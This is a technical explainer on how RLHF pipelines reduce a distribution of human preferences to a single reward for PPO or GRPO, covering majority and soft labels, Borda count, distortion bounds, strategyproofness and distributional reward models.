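# Turning a distribution of preferences into one reward number for PPO fine-tuning of language models

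## How PPO uses a reward, and what a preference distribution is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers show people two or more answers to the same prompt and ask which is best. They fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score new answers in place of a human rater. Then they train the language model to write answers that score well. The classic algorithm for this last stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning method.

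PPO needs one number for each answer, but people rarely agree on how good an answer is. Most readers may like it while a few find it useless or harmful. A rule, called a summary, has to turn this spread of opinions into a single score before PPO can use it. The average is the most familiar summary, and there are several others.

### One training step

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an early version of the method. The language model being trained is called the policy. It starts as a copy of an existing model, the reference policy, which stays fixed during training.

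A PPO step begins with a prompt x from a dataset. The policy generates a response y by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The reward model takes the prompt and the finished response and outputs a score r(x, y), say 0.5.

Training then subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_ref(y | x) is the reference policy's probability for the same response, and the KL coefficient β is the weight of the penalty. If the policy has become about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to write this response, the logarithm of that ratio is 2. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2, which leaves a reward of 0.3. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one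 probability distribution is from another. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the output varied and to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their style tasks, the labellers judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

PPO compares the 0.3 with a prediction from another network, called the value network or critic. This network uses the text so far to estimate how much reward the policy will get on average from that point on. The advantage is the reward the response received minus the value network's prediction. If the prediction halfway through the response was 0.1, and we treat R as a single reward given at the end, the token at that point has an advantage of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The response turned out better than predicted, so training should make that token more likely.

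*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, generalised advantage estimation. It blends the figure above with shorter-range estimates, which use rewards from only the next few tokens and the value network's prediction for the rest. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 controls the blend. At λ = 1, only the full return counts. A smaller λ usually makes the estimate less noisy, but it also carries over more of the value network's mistakes. The value network is trained to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the returns that the responses earned.

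Last comes the clipped update. Let ρ be the ratio of a token's probability under the policy being updated to its probability when the policy sampled it, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min{ ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A }

where clip holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once the token is 20% more likely than it was. With a negative advantage, it stops growing once the token is 20% less likely. The limit matters because training reuses each batch of responses. Ziegler and colleagues made four passes over batches of 512 or 1,024 responses, for two million responses in all, and without the clip a few lucky scores could move the policy a long way.

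The raters' opinions enter this chain only through the score r(x, y). The value network averages over the ways a response might continue, not over the people who might read it. PPO can therefore respond to disagreement among readers only to the extent that the summary builds it into the score.

### The objective and its optimum

Over many steps, PPO tries to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence:

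E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation runs over prompts from the dataset and responses from the policy. As Ziegler and colleagues note, one can write down the best possible policy for this objective:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to 1. To prove that π_opt maximizes the objective, we solve the formula for r and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt) for each prompt. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive and equals zero only when the policy is π_opt.

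Small differences in score can change the optimal policy a lot, because their effect is exponential. For two responses to the same prompt, the optimal policy's odds between them equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp(difference in score / β). Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of news articles and β = 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.1 in score multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a difference of 0.5 multiplies them by about 148. With β = 0.03, a difference of 0.1 multiplies them by 28. So two ways of reducing a preference distribution to one score can produce noticeably different policies if their scores for some response differ by only 0.1. Rescaling all the scores has the same effect on the optimum as changing β.

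Actual training runs stop short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a task where the true reward was a known classifier of positive sentiment, and they could estimate the optimal policy by reweighting samples from the reference policy. After two million responses, PPO was still well short of it, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula is best read as describing the policy that training moves towards.

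### PPO and GRPO in 2026

PPO is no longer the default everywhere. Its value network is often about as large as the policy, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the extra memory and computation as substantial. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a value network. It samples several responses to one prompt and scores each. A response's advantage is the difference between its score and the group's mean score, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Wei and colleagues report that open-source developers have largely abandoned value networks since DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO.

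Wei and colleagues also compared the two methods in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally performed better when each update used few responses. With larger batches, GRPO often outperformed the PPO variants that relied heavily on the value network and matched those that relied on it lightly. The reward in the language-model runs came from checking whether a task was solved, so the results provide little direct evidence about training on human preferences, where scores are noisier and more open to dispute.

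Switching from PPO to GRPO hardly affects the choice of how to summarize a preference distribution in one number, which the developer still has to make. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes GRPO as differing from PPO only in how it builds the advantage, with each response still receiving a scalar reward.

### The preference distribution

For one prompt and one response, the preference distribution gives the fraction of a population of people or judges that would assign each possible score. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling*, write these fractions as μ₁, …, μ_d, where d is the number of possible scores. They are non-negative and sum to 1. The distribution depends on the population, so the same response can have one preference distribution among doctors and another among patients.

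In a hypothetical example, people score two responses to the same prompt. Everyone gives response A a 0.5, while 87.5% of people give response B a 1 and the other 12.5% give it a −3. The scores come from Li and colleagues' scale, on which 1 means helpful and harmless, 0.5 means harmless but only moderately helpful, and −3 means unhelpful and harmful.

Both responses have a mean of 0.5, since 0.875 × 1 + 0.125 × (−3) = 0.5. If the mean is the reward, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between A and B. GRPO would also give them the same advantage if they appeared in the same group. A developer may accept this, or may think that a response one reader in eight finds harmful should rank below one that nobody minds. PPO can only make that distinction if the summary gives the two responses different rewards.

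Nobody observes a preference distribution directly. In *Human-Residual Steering*, Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) estimate it by dividing the number of raters who chose each score by the total number of raters, and they caution that a finite panel can differ from the population behind it. For response B, three raters picked at random would all give it a 1 about 67% of the time, and eight raters would include no objectors about 34% of the time. Lyu and colleagues cite a real example from ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Its creators collected 100 labels for each of a selected set of examples, and the majority label changed for 25% of the examples from one source and 32% of those from another.

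### Three kinds of spread

Some reward models output a distribution over scores, called a reward distribution, instead of a single score. This distribution does not necessarily describe what people think. Papers on the subject often use "uncertainty" to mean several different things, so it helps to check where any spread came from.

Disagreement is the spread that exists because people differ, as they do about response B but not response A. More data lets us estimate disagreement more precisely but does not remove it. When picking the best of four texts, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labellers less often, 38% of the time for sentiment and 46% for summaries of Reddit posts. Real differences of taste, carelessness and misread instructions all affect these rates, and their effects cannot be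 separated using the raw rates alone.

Model uncertainty exists because the reward model has seen too little data, and it can be large even where people agree completely. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same dataset with the same settings and got ten different scores for the same prompt and response. The ten models' scores for response A might vary in the same way, even though everyone scores it at 0.5. More data should bring the models' scores together. With enough ratings, ten models could also all give response B the same score while one person in eight still objects to it, so close agreement between reward models is not evidence that people agree.

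A standard identity, which *RewardUQ* (2026) sets out for preference data, separates the two. Let Y be the outcome of a comparison between two responses, X the prompt with those responses, and θ the parameters of the reward model, about which the developer is unsure. Then

Var[Y | X] = Var_θ( E[Y | X, θ] ) + E_θ( Var[Y | X, θ] )

The first term measures how much the predictions of different plausible models differ, which is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. The second measures how unpredictable the outcome remains, on average, within a single model. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which includes disagreement between people and careless labels.

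The meaning of the spread in reward scores depends on how the reward model is designed. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. *RewardUQ* points out that, under this assumption, each response has one fixed score and all the randomness is in the comparison, so the spread across several such reward models can only be model uncertainty. Other designs predict a mean and a variance for each response's score. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) treats that variance as a sign of ambiguity in the human data.

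The distinction between model uncertainty and disagreement among people matters for PPO because much of the work on reducing a reward distribution to one number starts from model uncertainty. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) replace the single score with a distribution to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. The distribution might come, for example, from a set of reward models or a Bayesian output layer. A developer can apply the same formula to disagreement between people, but a low score is then a real person's opinion rather than a possible mistake, so the formula needs a different justification. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) also distinguishes model uncertainty from variation among annotators, and observes that existing methods absorb the annotators'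 variation while training the reward model and then discard it during policy optimisation.

The last kind of spread comes from AI judges, language models that developers prompt to rate responses. Before a judge outputs its rating, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Keeping only the tokens for valid scores and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 gives a distribution that looks just like a preference distribution. It is tempting to use it as one because obtaining it takes almost no extra compute.

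The evidence for doing so is weak. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the spread of judges' score probabilities with the spread of human ratings. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations with several human verdicts each, the rank correlation was between 0.14 and 0.27 in most settings and absent in one. The prompt also changes the spread a good deal, though it has no effect on how much people disagree. When GPT-4o scored single responses on another benchmark, the average standard deviation of its score distribution was 0.103 (on a scale from 0 to 1) if it answered straight away and 0.039 if it wrote out its reasoning first. Some of the spread also comes from the model favoring certain numbers. On a 99-point scale, GPT-4o gave each multiple of five an average probability of 0.036 and the numbers next to them only 0.002.

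Those judges are now old, but a later measurement on another small model is no more encouraging. Lyu and colleagues compared the score probabilities of an unmodified judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with human ratings on 14 benchmarks. The average Jensen–Shannon distance was 0.565, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap.

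## How majority labels and pooled comparisons collapse the distribution first

Most pipelines replace the preference distribution with a summary before PPO starts. Few developers choose that summary deliberately; it follows from how they prepare the raters' votes and which loss function they use to train the reward model.

Raters usually compare two responses instead of scoring each one. If people always pick the response they would score higher, the 87.5% who give response B a 1 prefer it to response A, and the 12.5% who give it a −3 prefer A. A reward model with perfect data on this pair learns that B wins 87.5% of the time, so it scores B above A, even though both have a mean of 0.5. A comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much, so a score of −3 counts against B no more than a 0.4 would.

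### Majority labels and soft labels

Some datasets include several votes on each comparison. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) say the standard treatment is to replace split votes with the majority's choice. A 5–4 vote then looks the same as a 9–0 vote.

Split votes are common. The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons, each with verdicts from two crowdworkers and two screened experts. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts disagree on 50.1% of the items. Those items have no expert majority, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule has to pick the experts' label for half the dataset.

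Taking the majority also exaggerates how much people agree. If three random raters compare A and B, the majority favours B about 96% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a single rater. Larger panels push the majority figure towards 100%, so adding raters gives people who prefer A less influence on the labels.

The obvious alternative is a soft label, the fraction of raters who prefer one response. For a soft label p and a margin m between the two scores, the Bradley–Terry loss is

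−p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(m))

where σ is the logistic function. This loss is linear in p, so training on individual votes gives the same loss on average as training on their proportion. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, confirm this for a method that samples one vote per example at the start of each pass through the data. On a set of images with many human labels each, their sampling method did better than soft labels when only a few votes per image were available. Binary labels are therefore harmless in themselves, and the damage comes from taking the majority first.

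*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines what majority labels do to hate-speech classifiers. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the training posts. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, they chose only "hate speech" and "offensive". Annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels on these posts, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both, so misreading doesn't explain the disagreement well.

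A classifier trained on majority labels got 80% of the undisputed posts right but only 58% of the disputed ones. Soft labels barely changed either figure, but they reduced the model's average confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 when it misclassified posts on the hate/offensive boundary. The fall in confidence is the more relevant result here, because accuracy is scored against one right answer per post and so doesn't measure how well a model reproduces a split. Muhumuza and colleagues did not test reward models, and they present the extension to RLHF as a hypothesis.

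### What a soft label still hides

If 70% of raters prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can only express this as a score margin of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Very different populations can produce the same 70% preference for the first response. Everyone might mildly prefer it and choose it seven times out of ten, or 70% might love it and hate the second response while the other 30% feel the opposite. Fang and colleagues describe the model as absorbing disagreement by shrinking the margin, but careless labelling also shrinks it.

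PPO then treats the 0.85 as a difference in quality. With a KL coefficient of 1, the optimal policy would multiply the reference policy's odds between the two responses by 7/3, which roughly mirrors the vote. With a coefficient of 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, it would multiply them by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800. Unless the developer rescales the scores, the optimal policy would then almost always choose the majority's response over the other, even though 30% of readers preferred the other.

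Knowing who cast each vote would help tell the two populations apart. If each person gave two independent verdicts on the same pair, the mild leaners would repeat their answer 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while the members of the two camps would always repeat theirs. Most developers lose this information by pooling all the comparisons into one anonymous list.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, that with one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that is evenly and bitterly divided. Two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover the mix of voter types under mild structural conditions, but few public datasets allow this. *Whose Gold?* reports that preference datasets rarely keep each annotator's labels, and that HelpSteer2 comes with aggregated scores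 and no annotator identities.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. Annotator identity is one example, and the raters' instructions are another. They studied the effect of instructions using HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data under the opposite instruction, so that a reward model couldn't infer the instruction from the prompt. They then trained small reward models and tested them on 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

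| Training labels | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model makes a trade-off that nobody chose, in which it is fairly accurate on helpfulness but scores the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. The relabelling made the conflict sharper than in the original data, so the exact figures shouldn't be read as typical.

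### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out which compromise the training makes. For one prompt with n possible responses, let p(a, b) be the fraction of people who prefer response a to response b, with ties counting as half. The Borda count of a is its average probability of winning:

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

The sum in the Borda count includes the response's comparison with itself, counted as a tie. The count is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the 18th century. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs sampled uniformly at random, and a reward model that can assign every response any score. Under those conditions, Bradley–Terry training scores response a higher than response b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

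The proof is short. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which requires

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

The right-hand side is n times the Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of the score r(a) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on ranking tournament results.

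Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count and expected utility, the average of everyone's scores, rank responses in the same order under one condition. Each person's score for a response must be the response's average plus a personal deviation, with all the deviations drawn independently from one distribution, such as the same normal distribution. In that case, the reward model ranks responses as it would if it learned expected utility, which people often assume it does. The condition makes every response equally controversial, which is when a developer has the least reason to worry about the distribution. Responses A and B don't meet it because people disagree about B but not about A.

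In general, no algorithm can recover expected utility from comparisons alone. For example, if everyone scores response A 0, while half of people score response B 3 and the other half score it −1, B has the higher average, 1. If B's scores are instead 1 and −3, its average is −1. Half of people prefer each response in both cases, so the comparisons are identical. Any algorithm must therefore return the same ranking for both, and that ranking is wrong for at least one of them. Collecting more comparisons would not fix this, but collecting numerical ratings would, because a model that minimises squared error on them converges to the average.

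### Mentioning the grant

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A minority badly needs the information. We can attach some made-up scores:

| Response | 80% of users | 20% of users | Average |
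|---|---|---|---|
| Mention the grant | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Omit it | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Mentioning the grant is better in expected utility, by 2 to 0.8. But only 20% of users prefer the response that mentions it, so the fitted margin is ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, and PPO trains the chatbot to leave the grant out. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy would divide the odds of mentioning it by 4¹⁰, or about a million.

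Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case where the reward model gets the order wrong even though the majority agrees with expected utility in every comparison. Response P gets a 10 from 60% of people and a 0 from the rest. Q gets a 3 from 90% and a 1 from the other 10%, who all gave P a 0. R gets a 2 from everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2. P beats both of the others by 60% to 40%, but Q beats R by 90% to 10%, which raises Q's Borda count to 0.60, above P's 0.57. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failure of Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head to head.

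Borda count can also be calculated by ranking all the responses by each person's own scores, then averaging a response's percentile across people. Unlike expected utility, this gives a low-income student who scores the grant information 10 the same influence as one who scores it 0.1, since both rank it first.

That is bad for the low-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous" too. If we maximise the average, the 1% of users who score a response 100 outweigh the 99% who score it −1. An average also assumes that one person's 10 means the same as another's, which is hard to check. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses, though its critics reply that this rewards blandness.

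### The other responses in the pool

Developers usually take pairs from responses a language model has generated, and rarely sample them uniformly from all possible responses. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the theorem for any sampling distribution, provided both responses come from it independently. The Borda count then becomes the probability that a response beats a random one from that distribution, so its score depends on the responses it is compared with.

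If responses A and B are the only two being compared, B ranks first. Adding mediocre responses that everyone scores 0 helps A, because A beats each of them every time, while B beats each of them only 87.5% of the time. A and B tie when there are six mediocre responses, and A moves ahead when there are seven, although nobody has changed their mind about either response.

Seven paraphrases of one mediocre answer would have the same effect, and language models often produce near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses it represents. A set of paraphrases then counts for about as much as one response. The developer still has to decide which responses count as close to each other.

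Majority labels follow a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. B beats A and every mediocre response, so adding more mediocre responses can't put A ahead. But for P, Q and R, the Copeland rule puts P first, as expected utility does. Neither rule reliably tracks the average. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes loss functions that approximate the Copeland rule and other voting rules, which would at least let developers choose a rule deliberately.

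The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, whereas a real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. With independent scores, Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that this can fail when the reward is a linear function of fixed features. One set of parameters has to fit all the comparisons, and the most common kinds can dominate the fit. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) likens a limit on the size of the parameters to a budget that the comparisons compete for. In theory, reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss restores unanimity, according to work by Hollender and Kraiczy cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026). These results rest on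 constructed examples and do not show how often real reward models contradict a unanimous preference.

### How much average utility is at stake

The examples so far assume that people always choose the response they score higher. Real people sometimes choose the other one, and they do so more often when their preference is weak, so their comparisons carry some information about how strong their preferences are.

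In the grant example, dividing all the scores by 10 puts them between 0 and 1. Suppose each user prefers the response that mentions the grant with probability σ(ηd), where d is the user's score for mentioning it minus their score for omitting it, and η measures how consistent people are. At η = 10, the better-off users choose the grant response 27% of the time and the low-income users choose it almost always. The overall share is 41.5%, which gives a margin of −0.34, so the reward model still scores omitting the grant higher, but by much less than before. At η = 1, the overall share rises to 52.6% and the reward model ranks the two responses correctly. The logistic function is nearly a straight line for small differences, so averaging the choices comes close to averaging the scores.

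Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this into a general bound. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 5 means users could get as little as a fifth of the best achievable average utility. With no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, the distortion of RLHF is at least about η when η is large, and it grows no faster than η². With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains directly on pairwise preferences without a scalar reward, achieves that limit.

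The results are worse when the policy has to stay within a given KL divergence of the reference policy, which is the setting in which developers use PPO. The distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially with η, and if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently, it may have no bound in terms of η. These are worst cases, and typical losses could be far smaller, but they mean that a developer can't count on the KL penalty to limit the harm from a bad summary.

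### Incentives to misreport

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with P, Q and R, Q narrowly beats P. P's supporters score Q at 3 and R at 2, so if they are honest, they report preferring Q to R. If a quarter of them claim the opposite, Q's share against R falls from 90% to 75% and its Borda count drops to 0.55. P then wins with 0.57, and its supporters get a response they score at 10 instead of one they score at 3. Lying also raises the average score in this case, but in other cases it would lower it.

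In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study whether methods designed to handle diverse preferences are strategyproof, meaning that no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. They prove that two existing methods are not, and that one strategic labeller can make the policy from one of them almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, the labeller gains undue influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody actually cares about.

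Any strategyproof method, meaning one that fully protects against misreporting, can do as badly as 1/k of the best achievable average utility when there are k labellers. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one fixed labeller or always choose between the same two options. Both results describe worst cases, and neither measures how often annotators misreport in practice. Paid annotators with no stake in the finished model may have little reason to misreport.

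As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward function for each labeller and taking the median of the fitted parameters, with a pessimistic allowance for estimation error. An extreme report moves a median much less than it moves a mean. Under further assumptions about the policies and the data, labellers gain little by lying, and the policy approaches the optimum as the number of labellers and the data from each of them grow. The method requires a record of which labeller made each comparison, so a developer who has pooled the comparisons anonymously cannot use it.

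## Learning a distribution for each response

To account for disagreement, a developer needs a reward model that outputs more than one number per response. Researchers have built several kinds, and what the spread of their outputs represents depends on the training data and the loss.

| Output | Learns from | What the spread stands for | Summaries it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mean and variance | Comparisons | Disagreement and careless labels | Mean, penalised mean, quantiles, tail averages |
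| Probabilities of fixed score levels | Comparisons or ratings | Disagreement and careless labels | Any, to the nearest level |
| A set of quantiles | Ratings | Whatever makes ratings hard to predict, including disagreement | The quantiles and averages of them |
| Scores from several reward models | Usually comparisons | Model uncertainty | Mean, penalised mean, minimum |
| Samples from a diffusion head | Ratings or comparisons | Whatever makes the training scores hard to predict | Any, but roughly in the tails |
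| An AI judge's score-token probabilities | No extra training | Unclear, and only weakly related to disagreement | Any, to the nearest score |

### Gaussian and categorical outputs

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two designs that learn from ordinary comparisons. The first outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and treats the response's score as a random draw from the normal (Gaussian) distribution with those parameters. The psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled comparisons this way in 1927. If the scores of responses a and b are independent draws, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(a) − μ(b) and variance σ(a)² + σ(b)². Response a wins when the difference is positive, so

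P(a beats b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The training loss is minus the logarithm of this probability for the response that the rater chose. The design is cheap because it only adds one output to a language model that has to read the response anyway.

The second design is categorical. The developer fixes n evenly spaced score levels u₁ < … < uₙ, and the model outputs a probability p(uᵢ | a) for each level. Then

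P(a beats b) = Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(i, j)

where w(i, j) is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if uᵢ is lower. The loss is again minus the logarithm. The double sum adds little cost, since n is small compared with the size of the language model. Li and colleagues' reward model also outputs probabilities over score levels, but they train it with an optimal-transport loss.

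With nine levels from −3 to 1 in steps of 0.5, the categorical model can represent the preference distributions for responses A and B exactly, and it then correctly predicts that B wins 87.5% of the time. A Gaussian model with the correct means and standard deviations would give both responses a mean of 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 1.32 for B and almost none for A, so it would predict that B wins 50% of the time. To predict 87.5% with the same standard deviations, it would have to raise B's mean to about 2.02, which is higher than any score a reader gave.

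The Gaussian shape also limits the choice of summary. A Gaussian has no minimum, and each of its quantiles and tail averages is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, so choosing between them only changes the multiple. A Gaussian with B's true mean and standard deviation has a 10% quantile of −1.2 and a 20% quantile of −0.6, while B's true quantiles are −3 and 1.

The categorical model can learn a distribution of any shape, but comparisons don't determine how far apart the levels are, because the loss uses only their order. If the developer relabelled the lowest level from −3 to −300, every prediction would stay the same, but B's mean would fall from 0.5 to about −36.6. Any summary that uses the levels' values therefore depends partly on the developer's choice of scale.

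Both losses also assume that the two scores are independent, but the same person judges both responses. Suppose half of readers score two responses 3 and 2, and the other half score them 0 and −1. Everyone prefers the first response. A model that had learned both distributions correctly would still predict that the first response wins only 75% of the time, because it draws the two scores separately. Training would then push the distributions away from the truth to fit the unanimous comparisons.

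Still, the designs detect disagreement. In a synthetic test, Siththaranjan and colleagues represented each alternative by a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's score was a. From 0.8 upwards, the score was 2a or 0 with equal probability, depending on a variable hidden from the model. Both designs produced wide distributions for alternatives above 0.8.

They also tried the designs on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They measured r², the variance of the predicted means across responses divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response's distribution. A lower r² means that more of the variation comes from information the model isn't given. The Gaussian model's r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the pooled data. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

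### What comparisons leave open

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons alone do not determine a Gaussian reward model. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the means enter it only through their difference. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive factor also leaves it unchanged, because the factor cancels between the numerator and denominator of the fraction.

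For example, take two responses with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1. The predicted preference for the first is Φ(1/√2), or 76%. Means of 101 and 100 with the same standard deviations also give 76%, as do means of 10 and 0 with standard deviations of 10. Collecting more comparisons can't distinguish these models. The Bradley–Terry model sets the scale by fixing the amount of noise in advance, but adding a constant to every mean still leaves its predictions unchanged. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, each prompt could in principle have its own constant added to the means and its own factor multiplying the means and standard deviations.

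The constant does not change PPO's optimal policy, because it cancels in the normalising term Z(x). The factor rescales the rewards, which shifts the optimal policy just as changing the KL coefficient does.

The factor can also change which response gets the higher reward. Suppose the summary is the mean minus half the variance. A response with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 gets 0.5, while a response with mean 0.4 and almost no spread gets about 0.4. If we double all the means and standard deviations, the first response gets 2 − 2 = 0 and the second gets about 0.8. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this reversal, because the penalty grows at the same rate as the mean. The r² measure is also unaffected, because both of its variances grow by the same factor.

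### Fixing the scale with two thresholds

The remedy that Fang and colleagues propose is to add judgements of single responses. Choose a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which they call anchors, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response's score reaches each of them. Under the Gaussian model,

q₁ = Φ( (μ − τ₁)/σ ) and q₂ = Φ( (μ − τ₂)/σ )

Write z₁ and z₂ for the inverse normal values Φ⁻¹(q₁) and Φ⁻¹(q₂). The two equations become μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting the second from the first removes μ and gives

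σ = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for an acceptable answer and 1 for a good one. If 90% of readers put a response at 0 or above and 30% put it at 1 or above, then z₁ = 1.28 and z₂ = −0.52. The standard deviation is 1/1.80, or about 0.55, and the mean is 0.55 × 1.28, or about 0.71. One threshold would not be enough to determine both values, because a mean of 1.28 with a standard deviation of 1 also fits the 90% figure.

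A more divisive response might seem acceptable to 70% of readers and good to 50%. The same steps give a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.91. The Gaussian model predicts that it beats the first response 56% of the time. Nobody could tell from that percentage alone that its standard deviation is more than three times that of the first response.

The solution assumes that the scores are Gaussian. For response B, 87.5% of readers give a score of at least 0 and the same 87.5% give at least 1, so z₁ equals z₂ and the formula divides by zero. Fitting B alone would send both the mean and the standard deviation towards infinity. In a real reward model, parameters shared with other responses would limit both values, but a Gaussian would still fit B's two groups of readers poorly.

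The choice of thresholds also matters, because thresholds that are close together produce two labels with nearly the same information, and extreme thresholds give almost every response the same label. Fang and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error whose sampling part depends on the size of the smaller of the two datasets, so collecting many comparisons can't make up for having few threshold labels.

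In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, each threshold label came from a random draw of the response's score. Averaged over 20 runs, the two-anchor model estimated the true means and standard deviations more accurately than a Gaussian model trained on comparisons alone. One label per response can therefore be enough if it is like a randomly chosen reader's judgment, because the model pools information across similar responses.

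For the experiments on real data, Fang and colleagues used a different kind of label, because existing datasets rarely contain ratings of the right form. They took one score per response from either the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 or one of two AI judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles, which puts each response in a low, middle or high band. The training loss is the Gaussian comparison loss with soft labels, plus 0.1 times the cross-entropy for predicting the band.

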